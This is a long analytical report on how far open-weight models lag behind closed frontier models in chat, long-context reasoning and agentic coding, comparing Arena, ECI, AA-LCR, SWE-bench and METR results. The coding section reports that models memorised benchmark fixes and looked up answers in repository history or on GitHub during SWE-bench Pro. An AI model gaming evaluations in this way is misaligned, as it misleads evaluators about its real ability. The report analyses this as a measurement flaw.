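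The percentage is even more misleading when compared with figures in other units. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from a range of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. The 2023 figures can't be compared with the 2.7% because they are differences in test scores and it is a fraction of an Elo rating.

If people compared Claude Opus 4.6 with ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview 100 times and always picked a winner, they would choose Claude about 56 times. Most people would struggle to notice that difference in everyday use.

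But a model can come close to another in votes and still lag considerably in capability. In February 2025, o1 and DeepSeek R1 were nearly tied on Arena. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to 2025 was American, and Chinese models were always at least four months behind.

### Do voters reward capability?

Many requests are too easy to separate a strong model from a weaker one. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts on each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% of those on film recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to GPT-4, which may have raised both figures but would hardly explain the difference between them. The rating gap between two models therefore depends on what visitors ask, and Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors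 to be hobbyists and researchers.

Voters also miss errors. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check a sample of contests carefully, using search engines, and these experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. When the experts disagreed with voters, they mostly favored the stronger model. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of contests, whereas the two experts preferred it in 83% and 89%. Those rates imply a gap of about 200 Elo points for the voters, and about 270 and 370 for the experts. The sample was small, but it suggests that Arena understates a stronger model's lead.

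Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, was far more critical. It checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, citing cases where voters chose a confident, well-formatted answer over a correct one. The company has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes from the public. Still, its result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo against two much weaker models, which makes the better answer easier to spot. Claims of parity depend on comparisons between models of similar strength, where appearance is more likely to decide the vote.

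Arena's operators reply that style is part of good communication, but they accept that polish can hide errors and have added a separate leaderboard for factual accuracy. They also publish style-adjusted ratings, which Stanford HAI used for its series.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a different accusation, that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Developers could test several versions of a model in secret and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of many ratings is usually a little too high. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received 30%. When they trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar requests,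 rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena answered that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. It estimated that secret testing gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which faded to zero as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain there might not carry over to human votes.

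The reply is convincing on the size of the effect, but 11 points is still more than the 5-point and 7-point gaps that seemed to show near-parity in 2024 and 2025. It also doesn't settle whether developers can train a model to please voters without making it more capable. The effect could lengthen or shorten the measured lag. Closed labs received more data, which would widen the gap, but Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight, did the most secret testing, which would narrow it.

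A third possible problem is that voters' standards change over time, but this matters less for rankings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that never changed. In fourteen pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But among decisive votes, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024. Arena's rankings are therefore reasonably consistent, though they measure what people like in everyday conversation better than capability.

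### Cheaper rather than stronger

The followers caught up while the leaders were hardly improving at chat. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has 129.8, a gain of four points in 20 months. At the pace of the reasoning models that came next, a four-point gain took about three and a half months.

Cloutier and colleagues attribute the slow progress to OpenAI's priorities, since the company built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. At launch, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo and $5 for GPT-4o. Meanwhile, its researchers were working on the reasoning model that became o1. OpenAI's priorities can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and Google had strong incentives to overtake GPT-4 by a wide margin and did not manage it in this period. Improving on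 GPT-4 was probably hard as well.

The leaders' pause after GPT-4 accounts for much of the convergence in scores. The average pace for models without reasoning training was 6 ECI points a year. If the leaders had improved at that pace after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 would have been 8 points behind the frontier at release rather than 3. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the gap would have been 17. Arena ratings show a similar pattern. From early 2023 to February 2025, the best American rating rose by 83 points, from 1,322 to 1,405, while the best open-weight rating rose by about 255.

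The fourteen months DeepSeek took to match GPT-4 did not depend on what OpenAI released next, because GPT-4's level was fixed on the day it came out. But the pause helps explain why the lag behind GPT-4o was only half as long. GPT-4o was only slightly better than GPT-4, and DeepSeek was already close to GPT-4 when GPT-4o came out. The fall from fourteen months to seven is therefore weak evidence that followers had become twice as fast.

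DeepSeek V3 also caught up only with the best conventional chatbot. By then the strongest models were reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been released three months earlier.

### Chat in late 2026

The tests that once separated chatbots no longer do. In early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests in the SemiAnalysis composite, scored within about four percentage points of one another, according to Stanford HAI. The open-weight Qwen3.5-397B scored 87.8%, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 87.4%. On Arena, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March, so the highest-rated of the four would be expected to beat the lowest in only 53% of votes.

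Closed models have nevertheless kept a small lead in voters' preferences. *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, July 2026) found that open-weight models had repeatedly matched closed ones on Arena but had never led by a clear margin. For ordinary conversation, price may now matter more than the remaining difference in quality. Tunguz, a technology investor, calculated that the typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less.

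## Long-context reasoning, 2023 to 2026

Long-context reasoning includes both working through a problem in a long chain of thought and using long inputs. The history of long reasoning is fairly clear, and DeepSeek took between four and nine months to match OpenAI. The evidence on long inputs is weaker. The advertised limits are easy to date, but few tests compare how well the leading closed and open-weight models use long inputs.

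### Window sizes

A model's context window is the limit on how many tokens it can read and write in total. In May 2023 Anthropic raised Claude's context window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. To demonstrate the larger window, the company gave the model the whole of *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens), with one line changed to make the narrator a software engineer, and asked it to find the change (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023).

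Claude lost the lead in context length in November 2023, when OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo a 128,000-token window. Willison (2023), in *Introducing Claude 2.1*, counted this as the loss of one of Claude's main selling points. Anthropic regained the lead on 21 November with Claude 2.1's 200,000-token window (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023). Google reached a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024.

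The lag at each size depends heavily on the choice of follower:

| Window | First leading closed model | Open-weight follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Claude, May 2023 | Yi-34B-200K, November 2023 | 6 months |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B (128,000), July 2024 | 14 months |
| | | Kimi K2 (128,000), July 2025 | 26 months |
| 200,000 | Claude 2.1, November 2023 | Yi-34B-200K, November 2023 | none |
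| 1 million | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Llama 4 Scout (10 million), April 2025 | 14 months |
| | | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 29 months |

The Chinese start-up 01.AI was first to offer a 200,000-token context window, publishing its open-weight Yi-34B-200K about two weeks before Claude 2.1 came out. Meta advertised 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models it released, which is five times the two million that TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts* lists for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moonshot's Kimi models were much closer to the frontier in general ability than either of these open-weight models, yet they trailed the leaders by more than two years at both 100,000 and one million tokens. The lag in context length ranges from nothing to 29 months and is longest for the stronger developers, so it can't be a measure of capability.

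By September 2026 the differences in context window size had almost disappeared. *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (2026), from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, found that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all had windows of about a million tokens. The leaders had more or less stopped advancing, as they had in chat after GPT-4. Google first offered a million tokens in February 2024, and its main models had about the same limit two and a half years later.

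### Harder tests than finding one fact

Anthropic's *Gatsby* demonstration was an early needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one fact in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for it. Such tests are easy, partly because the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model only has to find the match. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a needle result at 512,000 tokens for a Korean model, but the developers support no more than 256,000. They regard the result as evidence that the model can retrieve a fact at that length, not that it understands the text.

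Researchers have made the task harder in several ways. RULER also uses artificial text, but models must follow chains of references, combine scattered items and answer questions. *ATLAS* (2026) dropped RULER's tasks on combining items because frontier models were already close to the maximum score. NoLiMa keeps the single hidden fact but removes the words it shares with the question. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden.

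OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) test gives a model a long conversation containing several near-identical requests, or "needles", such as requests for poems on the same subject. The model must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third. Difficulty depends on the number of needles as well as the length of the conversation. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect with four needles on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. With eight needles it scored 77.0%, compared with 29.6% for its predecessor, released four weeks earlier.

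In GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, the model reads a long list of links between points. It must then name every point that is a given number of steps from a starting point, or every point that links directly to that starting point.

Other tests use more realistic material. Fiction.LiveBench consists of questions about long stories, with answers that depend on events spread over many chapters. *TrajLong* (2026) describes LongBench v2 as a set of multiple-choice questions about documents, past conversations, software projects and tables.

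AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in August 2025, has 100 questions on 30 sets of real documents, each about 100,000 tokens long. A question might require comparing financial figures across several company reports, and no document states the answer directly. Human testers got 40% to 60% of the questions right at the first attempt, and each question was answered correctly by at least one tester.

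Researchers disagree about how much reasoning these tests require. *LEAPS* (2026) argues that MRCR, GraphWalks and LongBench v2 by design measure only recall. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) points out that GraphWalks can't be solved in a single pass along the links, which makes it harder than ordinary tests of following references. The criticism in *LEAPS* fits MRCR best, since a model can score well on it by finding the right passage and copying it.

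### Scores at equal length

The clearest comparisons between leading closed and open-weight models come from AA-LCR and from DeepSeek's own tests at a million tokens:

| Test and input length | Best closed model tested | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR, about 100,000 tokens (August 2025) | o3: 69.3 | Qwen3 235B: 67 |
| AA-LCR, about 100,000 tokens (July 2026) | GPT-5.5: 74.3 | Kimi K3: 74.7 |
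| MRCR, 1 million tokens (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6: 92.9 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 83.5 |
| CorpusQA, 1 million tokens (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 62.0 |

AA-LCR gives a rough estimate of the lag in usable context length. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Alibaba released the 2507 reasoning version of Qwen3 235B just over three months later. Qwen scored 2.3 points below o3's 69.3, but a score near 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the two models may have been equally good. If matching o3 requires a higher score, the lag is at most 14 months. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 71.3 in the July 2026 results, but another open-weight model may have passed 69.3 earlier.

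Catching up with GPT-5.5 took less time. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and K3 scored 0.4 points higher. But the leaders had hardly improved on this test, so the two cases don't show that followers had become faster. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scored 67.7, less than o3 had scored a year earlier. Claude Fable 5 was ahead of GLM-5.2 on general indexes but scored 1.3 points lower here.

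The test itself may have caused part of that plateau. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI model that grades the answers with a stronger one. Kimi K3 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7, 14 points above its July score, so old and new scores can't be combined to calculate a lag. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 86.3, so small differences near the top probably mean little.

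The best evidence at a million tokens comes from DeepSeek, a lagging developer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the company's own model with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models that DeepSeek retested under the same settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Gemini by 7.2 points on MRCR and by 8.2 on CorpusQA, which is closer to real document work, but trailed Claude by more than nine points on both. DeepSeek omitted GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its queries. DeepSeek reports that V4's retrieval is very stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that, so its usable window on demanding tasks is shorter than a million tokens.

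Closed labs also differ from one another. *Long Context on MRCR*, on the site Wizwand, lists January 2026 scores of 89.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 55.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek was therefore far behind Google in this ability but level with Anthropic's mid-sized model. These scores do not measure how much DeepSeek improved with V4, because V3.2 could not accept inputs as long as those in the million-token test.

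Some smaller models have also scored similarly. *GraphNIAH* (2026) asks questions about real networks buried in irrelevant text, and varies the kind of text. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, answered 41% to 50% correctly, and the small open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 38% to 46%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was far ahead of both, at 72% to 88%. As the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, while Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, but given Gemini's 11-point drop, the study may have been too small to detect an effect of length.

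### What is missing for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model of summer 2026. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), prominently featured the model's million-token context window, but scaling01 noticed that none of the post's 35 benchmarks tested long inputs. The later model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, added AA-LCR, a benchmark whose documents fill only a tenth of the window.

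In September 2026 IntuitionLabs searched for K3 results on RULER, LongBench and MRCR, and for needle tests at 500,000 or a million tokens, and found none from Moonshot or anyone else. It also warned that Moonshot had chosen the rival models in its AA-LCR comparison, although Artificial Analysis had produced the scores. K3 may well be good at long inputs, but the only public evidence above 100,000 tokens came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. K3 did no better on that test with its full million-token window (90.4%) than when its harness condensed earlier material after 300,000 tokens (91.2%).

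Evidence is also lacking for models other than K3. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that context windows have grown faster than the benchmarks for testing them, because artificial tasks are unrealistic and people take a long time to write good questions about very long documents. *LEAPS* tests some models at 512,000 tokens, but compares all of its models only up to 128,000.

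Results also vary by subject. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records. The top three models on it are all closed, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of only 43.9%. The three-month lag on AA-LCR, where an open-weight model leads, is therefore not representative of long inputs in general.

### Why long inputs are expensive

In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every token before it. An input of *n* tokens therefore requires about *n*²/2 comparisons, so a million tokens require 100 times as many as 100,000. The model also stores information about every earlier token, so memory use grows in proportion to the input's length. OpenAI's prices reflect these demands. According to IntuitionLabs, GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per input token, and one and a half times as much per output token, once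 the input passes 272,000 tokens.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both published ways to reduce the computation and memory that long contexts require. DeepSeek-V4 merges the stored information on several neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers read only the most relevant entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and read every entry. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, the model needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory.

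Moonshot instead changed what most of the layers store. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary rather than a record of every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that, for each new token, the layer retrieves what the summary already holds on that subject, compares it with the new information and writes in only the difference. Old information gradually fades unless the model has learned to keep it. The other 24 layers still use full attention, so they can recover details that the summary has lost. According to Moonshot, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, the model generates text up to 6.3 times faster at million-token lengths as a result.

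Other developers can copy these designs. AliceAI's developers tested Kimi Delta Attention themselves and found that it improved mathematics scores by about two to six points over a similar earlier method. They then adopted it with nearly the same ratio of layers as K3.

How well such models use the far end of the window is less certain. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines a known fault in which models direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Tests of an earlier fix measured the fault directly, but only up to 128,000 tokens. Moonshot tested up to a million tokens but reported benchmark scores, not direct measurements of the fault. The published work therefore provides better evidence of how followers could make long windows practical than of how well those windows work.

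### How the two abilities came together

A chain of thought also takes up space in the context window, so attention that uses less compute helps a model produce longer reasoning as well as handle longer inputs. DeepSeek gives this as a reason for redesigning attention in V4, whose most thorough mode had a 384,000-token window even in tests with short questions.

Reasoning also improves performance on long inputs. On MRCR at a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44.7 when it answered immediately and 83.3 when it reasoned first. On CorpusQA, reasoning raised its score from 35.6 to 56.5, and the longest reasoning raised it to 62.0. Nearly all of V4's ability to compete with Gemini on long inputs therefore depended on its chain of thought.

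This was not yet true of the first reasoning models. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-LCR in 2025, GPT-4.1, a model with a million-token window and no reasoning training, did better at using long documents than OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, even though R1 had nearly caught up with the leader at solving hard short problems.

### From o1-preview to R1-0528

Chains of thought matter most in mathematics. On the February 2026 problems of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.7% without reasoning and 94.0% with it. OpenAI introduced this kind of reasoning with o1-preview on 12 September 2024, but its rivals already knew the general direction. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research on it by mid-2024.

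DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, and an improved version, R1-0528, on 28 May, 258 days after o1-preview. Raschka gives the open-weight lag as 130 days, while Cloutier and colleagues give 8.5 months, or 258 days. Both count from o1-preview's release, so they disagree only about whether the January version of R1 had caught up.

Raschka takes R1's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and finds the first closed model that equalled or exceeded it, which was o1-preview. This gives a lag of 130 days. To get that figure, R1 only had to beat every closed model older than o1-preview, so it could have scored well below o1-preview itself. Kimi K2.6's shortest lag also came from comparing the follower with the first leader above it.

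Cloutier and colleagues measure how long an open model takes to reach the leader's score. Their tests for this era included the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very specialised doctoral-level questions. R1 was 12.1 points behind the leader on the composite, and R1-0528 closed that gap with a score of 78.

The two figures are compatible because R1 was better than any closed model from before the reasoning era but not as good as OpenAI's first reasoning model on the hardest questions. The 8.5-month figure is more relevant to how long open-weight developers took to match o1, but it may still be too high. It counts from almost three months before OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024. Cloutier and colleagues refer to the leader simply as o1, and if the score to beat was the full version's, the lag was 5.7 months.

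Easier measures, such as Arena votes, also favoured the January model, R1. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless dismiss its practical importance, claiming that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They offer no usage data, and the claim is hard to believe of a model that so many people downloaded. Still, matching o1 on exam questions did not make R1 a substitute for it at work.

### Matching o3

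OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, six weeks before DeepSeek reached o1's level with R1-0528. By then the frontier was rising more than twice as fast on Epoch AI's index as it had before reasoning models. Cloutier and colleagues measure only the time taken to match the first model of the era and give no lag for o3.

Epoch's index puts an upper limit of about twelve months on the lag behind o3. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, about that long after o3's release, and o3 must have scored below GPT-5's 150.0. An earlier model may have passed o3 first. If R1-0528 had only just reached o1, as the SemiAnalysis tests indicate, the lag behind o3 was between six weeks and a year. For long inputs, the corresponding upper limit from AA-LCR was 14 months.

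DeepSeek itself estimates a smaller lag for 2026, of about three to six months. It bases this on standard reasoning tests, reporting that V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer has little reason to exaggerate its own lag, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower.

The scores behind this estimate show how much depends on the difficulty of the questions:

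| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 (GPT-5.4) |
| Harvard-MIT tournament, February 2026 | 95.2% | 97.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Apex Shortlist, hard competition mathematics | 90.2% | 89.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Apex, the hardest of the mathematics sets | 38.3% | 60.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

V4-Pro matched or nearly matched the leading models on tests where those models scored around 90% or more, but trailed by 22.6 points on the one test where they scored well below the maximum. The programming result is the least certain because DeepSeek calculated the ratings itself from 14 past contests.

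Kimi K3 showed the same weakness in July. According to scaling01, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. K3's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, compared with about five on the general index.

Reasoning also did not become easier to match over time. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, calculated the open-weight lag separately for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout, but the lag in coding shrank sharply while the lag on most of the other tests grew moderately.

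## Agentic coding, 2025 to 2026

Followers have gained the most ground in coding. An open-weight model took about five months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, the first model in the agentic tier, and by mid-2026 open-weight models matched recent closed ones on some public tests. But the two most quoted tests turned out to contain many faulty tasks, and some companies that had tried both kinds of model still preferred Claude for daily work.

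### From single functions to whole projects

With a chatbot, the model wrote a function, and the programmer pasted it into the program, ran it and copied any error message back into the chat. A harness automates that loop. The model outputs an action, such as editing a file or running a command, the harness performs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then outputs the next action. The loop ends when the model indicates that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

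The start-up Cognition demonstrated an early coding agent, Devin, in March 2024, but Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with the first combination of model and harness that really worked. Anthropic made its harness, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. They report that the company's annualised revenue has since grown by more than $65 billion, though not all of that comes from coding.

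Epoch AI also concluded, in a review of one popular coding test, that the harness determines the result as much as the model's ability does. Vals AI, a company that tests models, therefore ran that test giving every model the same minimal harness, with a command line as the only tool. Closed models still beat open-weight ones, most clearly on tasks that would take a person 15 minutes to an hour, so better harnesses do not fully explain their lead.

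### How evaluators grade a coding agent

The most common method uses a real project's own tests. SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of bugs that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. After the model changes the code, the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The rest passed before and should still pass, which checks that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets no credit for the task if any of these tests fails. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, the version most developers quoted.

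Terminal tests such as Terminal-Bench cover a wider range of work. The model gets a command line and a goal, such as repairing a broken installation, and a script checks the machine's final state.

A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, may refuse a change even if it passes every test. METR, a research group that studies how much AI can do on its own, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed, and they would have refused many of them (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

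Cognition built FrontierCode around that standard. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task. They wrote rules for judging whether a change works, avoids damage, and follows the project's conventions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* states that each model tries every task five times and that an attempt scores zero if it breaks any rule marked as a "blocker". Cognition says the test wrongly accepts bad work 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, a rival test. Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, so it has a stake in how people measure such agents.

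To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. This measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person.

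### Passing Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

The SemiAnalysis agentic set has four tests: Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE for work with code and computers, BrowseComp-Plus for web research, and τ³-banking for customer service. On the average score across the four, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026 with 56.3, a lag of 4.8 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June with 72.4, a lag of six months.

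GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, the other closed model, so six months is the better estimate of how long open-weight developers took to match that winter's leading score. That estimate also weakens the study's claim that the catch-up time halves with each era. The catch-up times are 20, 8.5 and 4.8 months when the last is measured against Opus 4.5. Measuring it against GPT-5.2 raises the last figure to 6 months, which is still a decline from 8.5 but a much smaller one.

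Web research and customer service make up half of each average, so neither result measures coding alone.

### From 440 days to 106 on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has a longer record, and the lag on it has shrunk. The website Citizen Hacker, which tracks how soon freely available models could match Mythos Preview, measured the lag with the same threshold method used for WeirdML. Citizen Hacker's *The Metric* sets seven thresholds, from 49% to 94%. *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, also from Citizen Hacker, reports that the lag fell over roughly two years, from about 440 days at the 49% threshold to about 106 days at 80%.

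The dates near the top of the scale are sensitive to chance. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, about a point a month. On a 500-task test, five lucky successes add one point, which could shift the date a model crosses a threshold by about a month. The trend also leaves out every threshold that open-weight models had not yet crossed.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the task description did not mention. In one task, the tests looked for a new function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other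 tests checked for repairs to several faults when the description covered only one.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, are faulty. OpenAI judged them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. A model with no inside knowledge should therefore struggle to score much above 84%, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

OpenAI also found that models had such knowledge. The faults and their fixes are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions almost word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the name of a required setting from the project's later release notes.

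METR was less worried about unfair failures. In its small check of 27 faults, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be concentrated. The tests were reasonably fair when models scored 49% but had become unreliable by the time models scored 80%.

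This makes the 440-day figure more reliable than the 106-day one. OpenAI probed only closed models, so it is unclear whether memorisation helped leaders or followers more. Followers cross a given threshold with newer models, so the solutions have had more time to spread through their training data, which probably shortens the measured lag. But even if the latest lag were about 200 days rather than 106, in line with the WeirdML study's estimate for public tests in general, it would still have fallen by more than half. The downward trend is therefore believable, but the latest value is too imprecise to extrapolate from.

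### The replacement lasted less than five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. An open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, soon led the publicly available models on it. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Closes the Gap* (2026), a blog post from 6 May, reports 58.4% for GLM-5.1, 57.7% for GPT-5.4, which was then two months old, and 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4 was about five tasks. Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, had already scored 77.8%.

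OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, 2026). In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a human-supervised automated review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The other broken tasks, about a quarter of the test, might reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest of the test would score roughly 76%, yet the best score on the public set had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

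Some models were also looking up the answers. In the original set-up, a project's history of code changes could include the fix the model was supposed to write. The Center for AI Safety hid this history and blocked access to GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after catching models copying fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

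The coding company Cursor measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.8. Hyrax (2026) reports that the model retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, and that its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access. The score fell by only a sixth, so Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved most of the tasks where it retrieved the fix without doing so. But the 14-point drop is twenty times GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4, so the lead is evidence of a rough tie at most.

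### Coding compared with seventeen other measures

In Dborin's comparison of 18 Artificial Analysis measures, the average lag stayed just under five months. The coding index was the exception, with its lag falling from 15 months to one or two.

The average stayed flat while coding improved by 13 or 14 months, so followers did not become faster in general. The other 17 measures must have worsened by an average of about 0.8 months each.

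Dborin's title comes from the headline Intelligence Index, where a straight line through the shrinking lag reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin rightly distrusted that forecast because of the other measures. By Raschka's figures, which use a different Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on that date. The one-to-two-month coding lag comes from one set of public tests in mid-2026. On the US government's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 did worse than the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

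### Time horizons and the missing Chinese models

Time horizons should be a good check on these results, since they measure performance on long tasks directly and METR keeps many of its tasks private. In METR's preliminary tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed about as well as the frontier models of late 2024, a lag of roughly six to nine months. That is longer than the lag the coding index shows now.

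The comparison stops after November 2025, when METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The updates METR listed over the next six months include no newer Chinese or open-weight model. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, for which it had no results for Chinese models, as a forum user noted in *louismegatron's shortform*. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritises tests that inform judgements about risk. Open-weight models also need extra preparation, because METR must find a company that runs them correctly and does not store its private tasks.

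The forum post used the older data to argue that the gap matters less than it seems. If a model has a chance *p* of completing a task, and attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts. On that basis, a Chinese model run twice could match the best American model of its time and still cost less.

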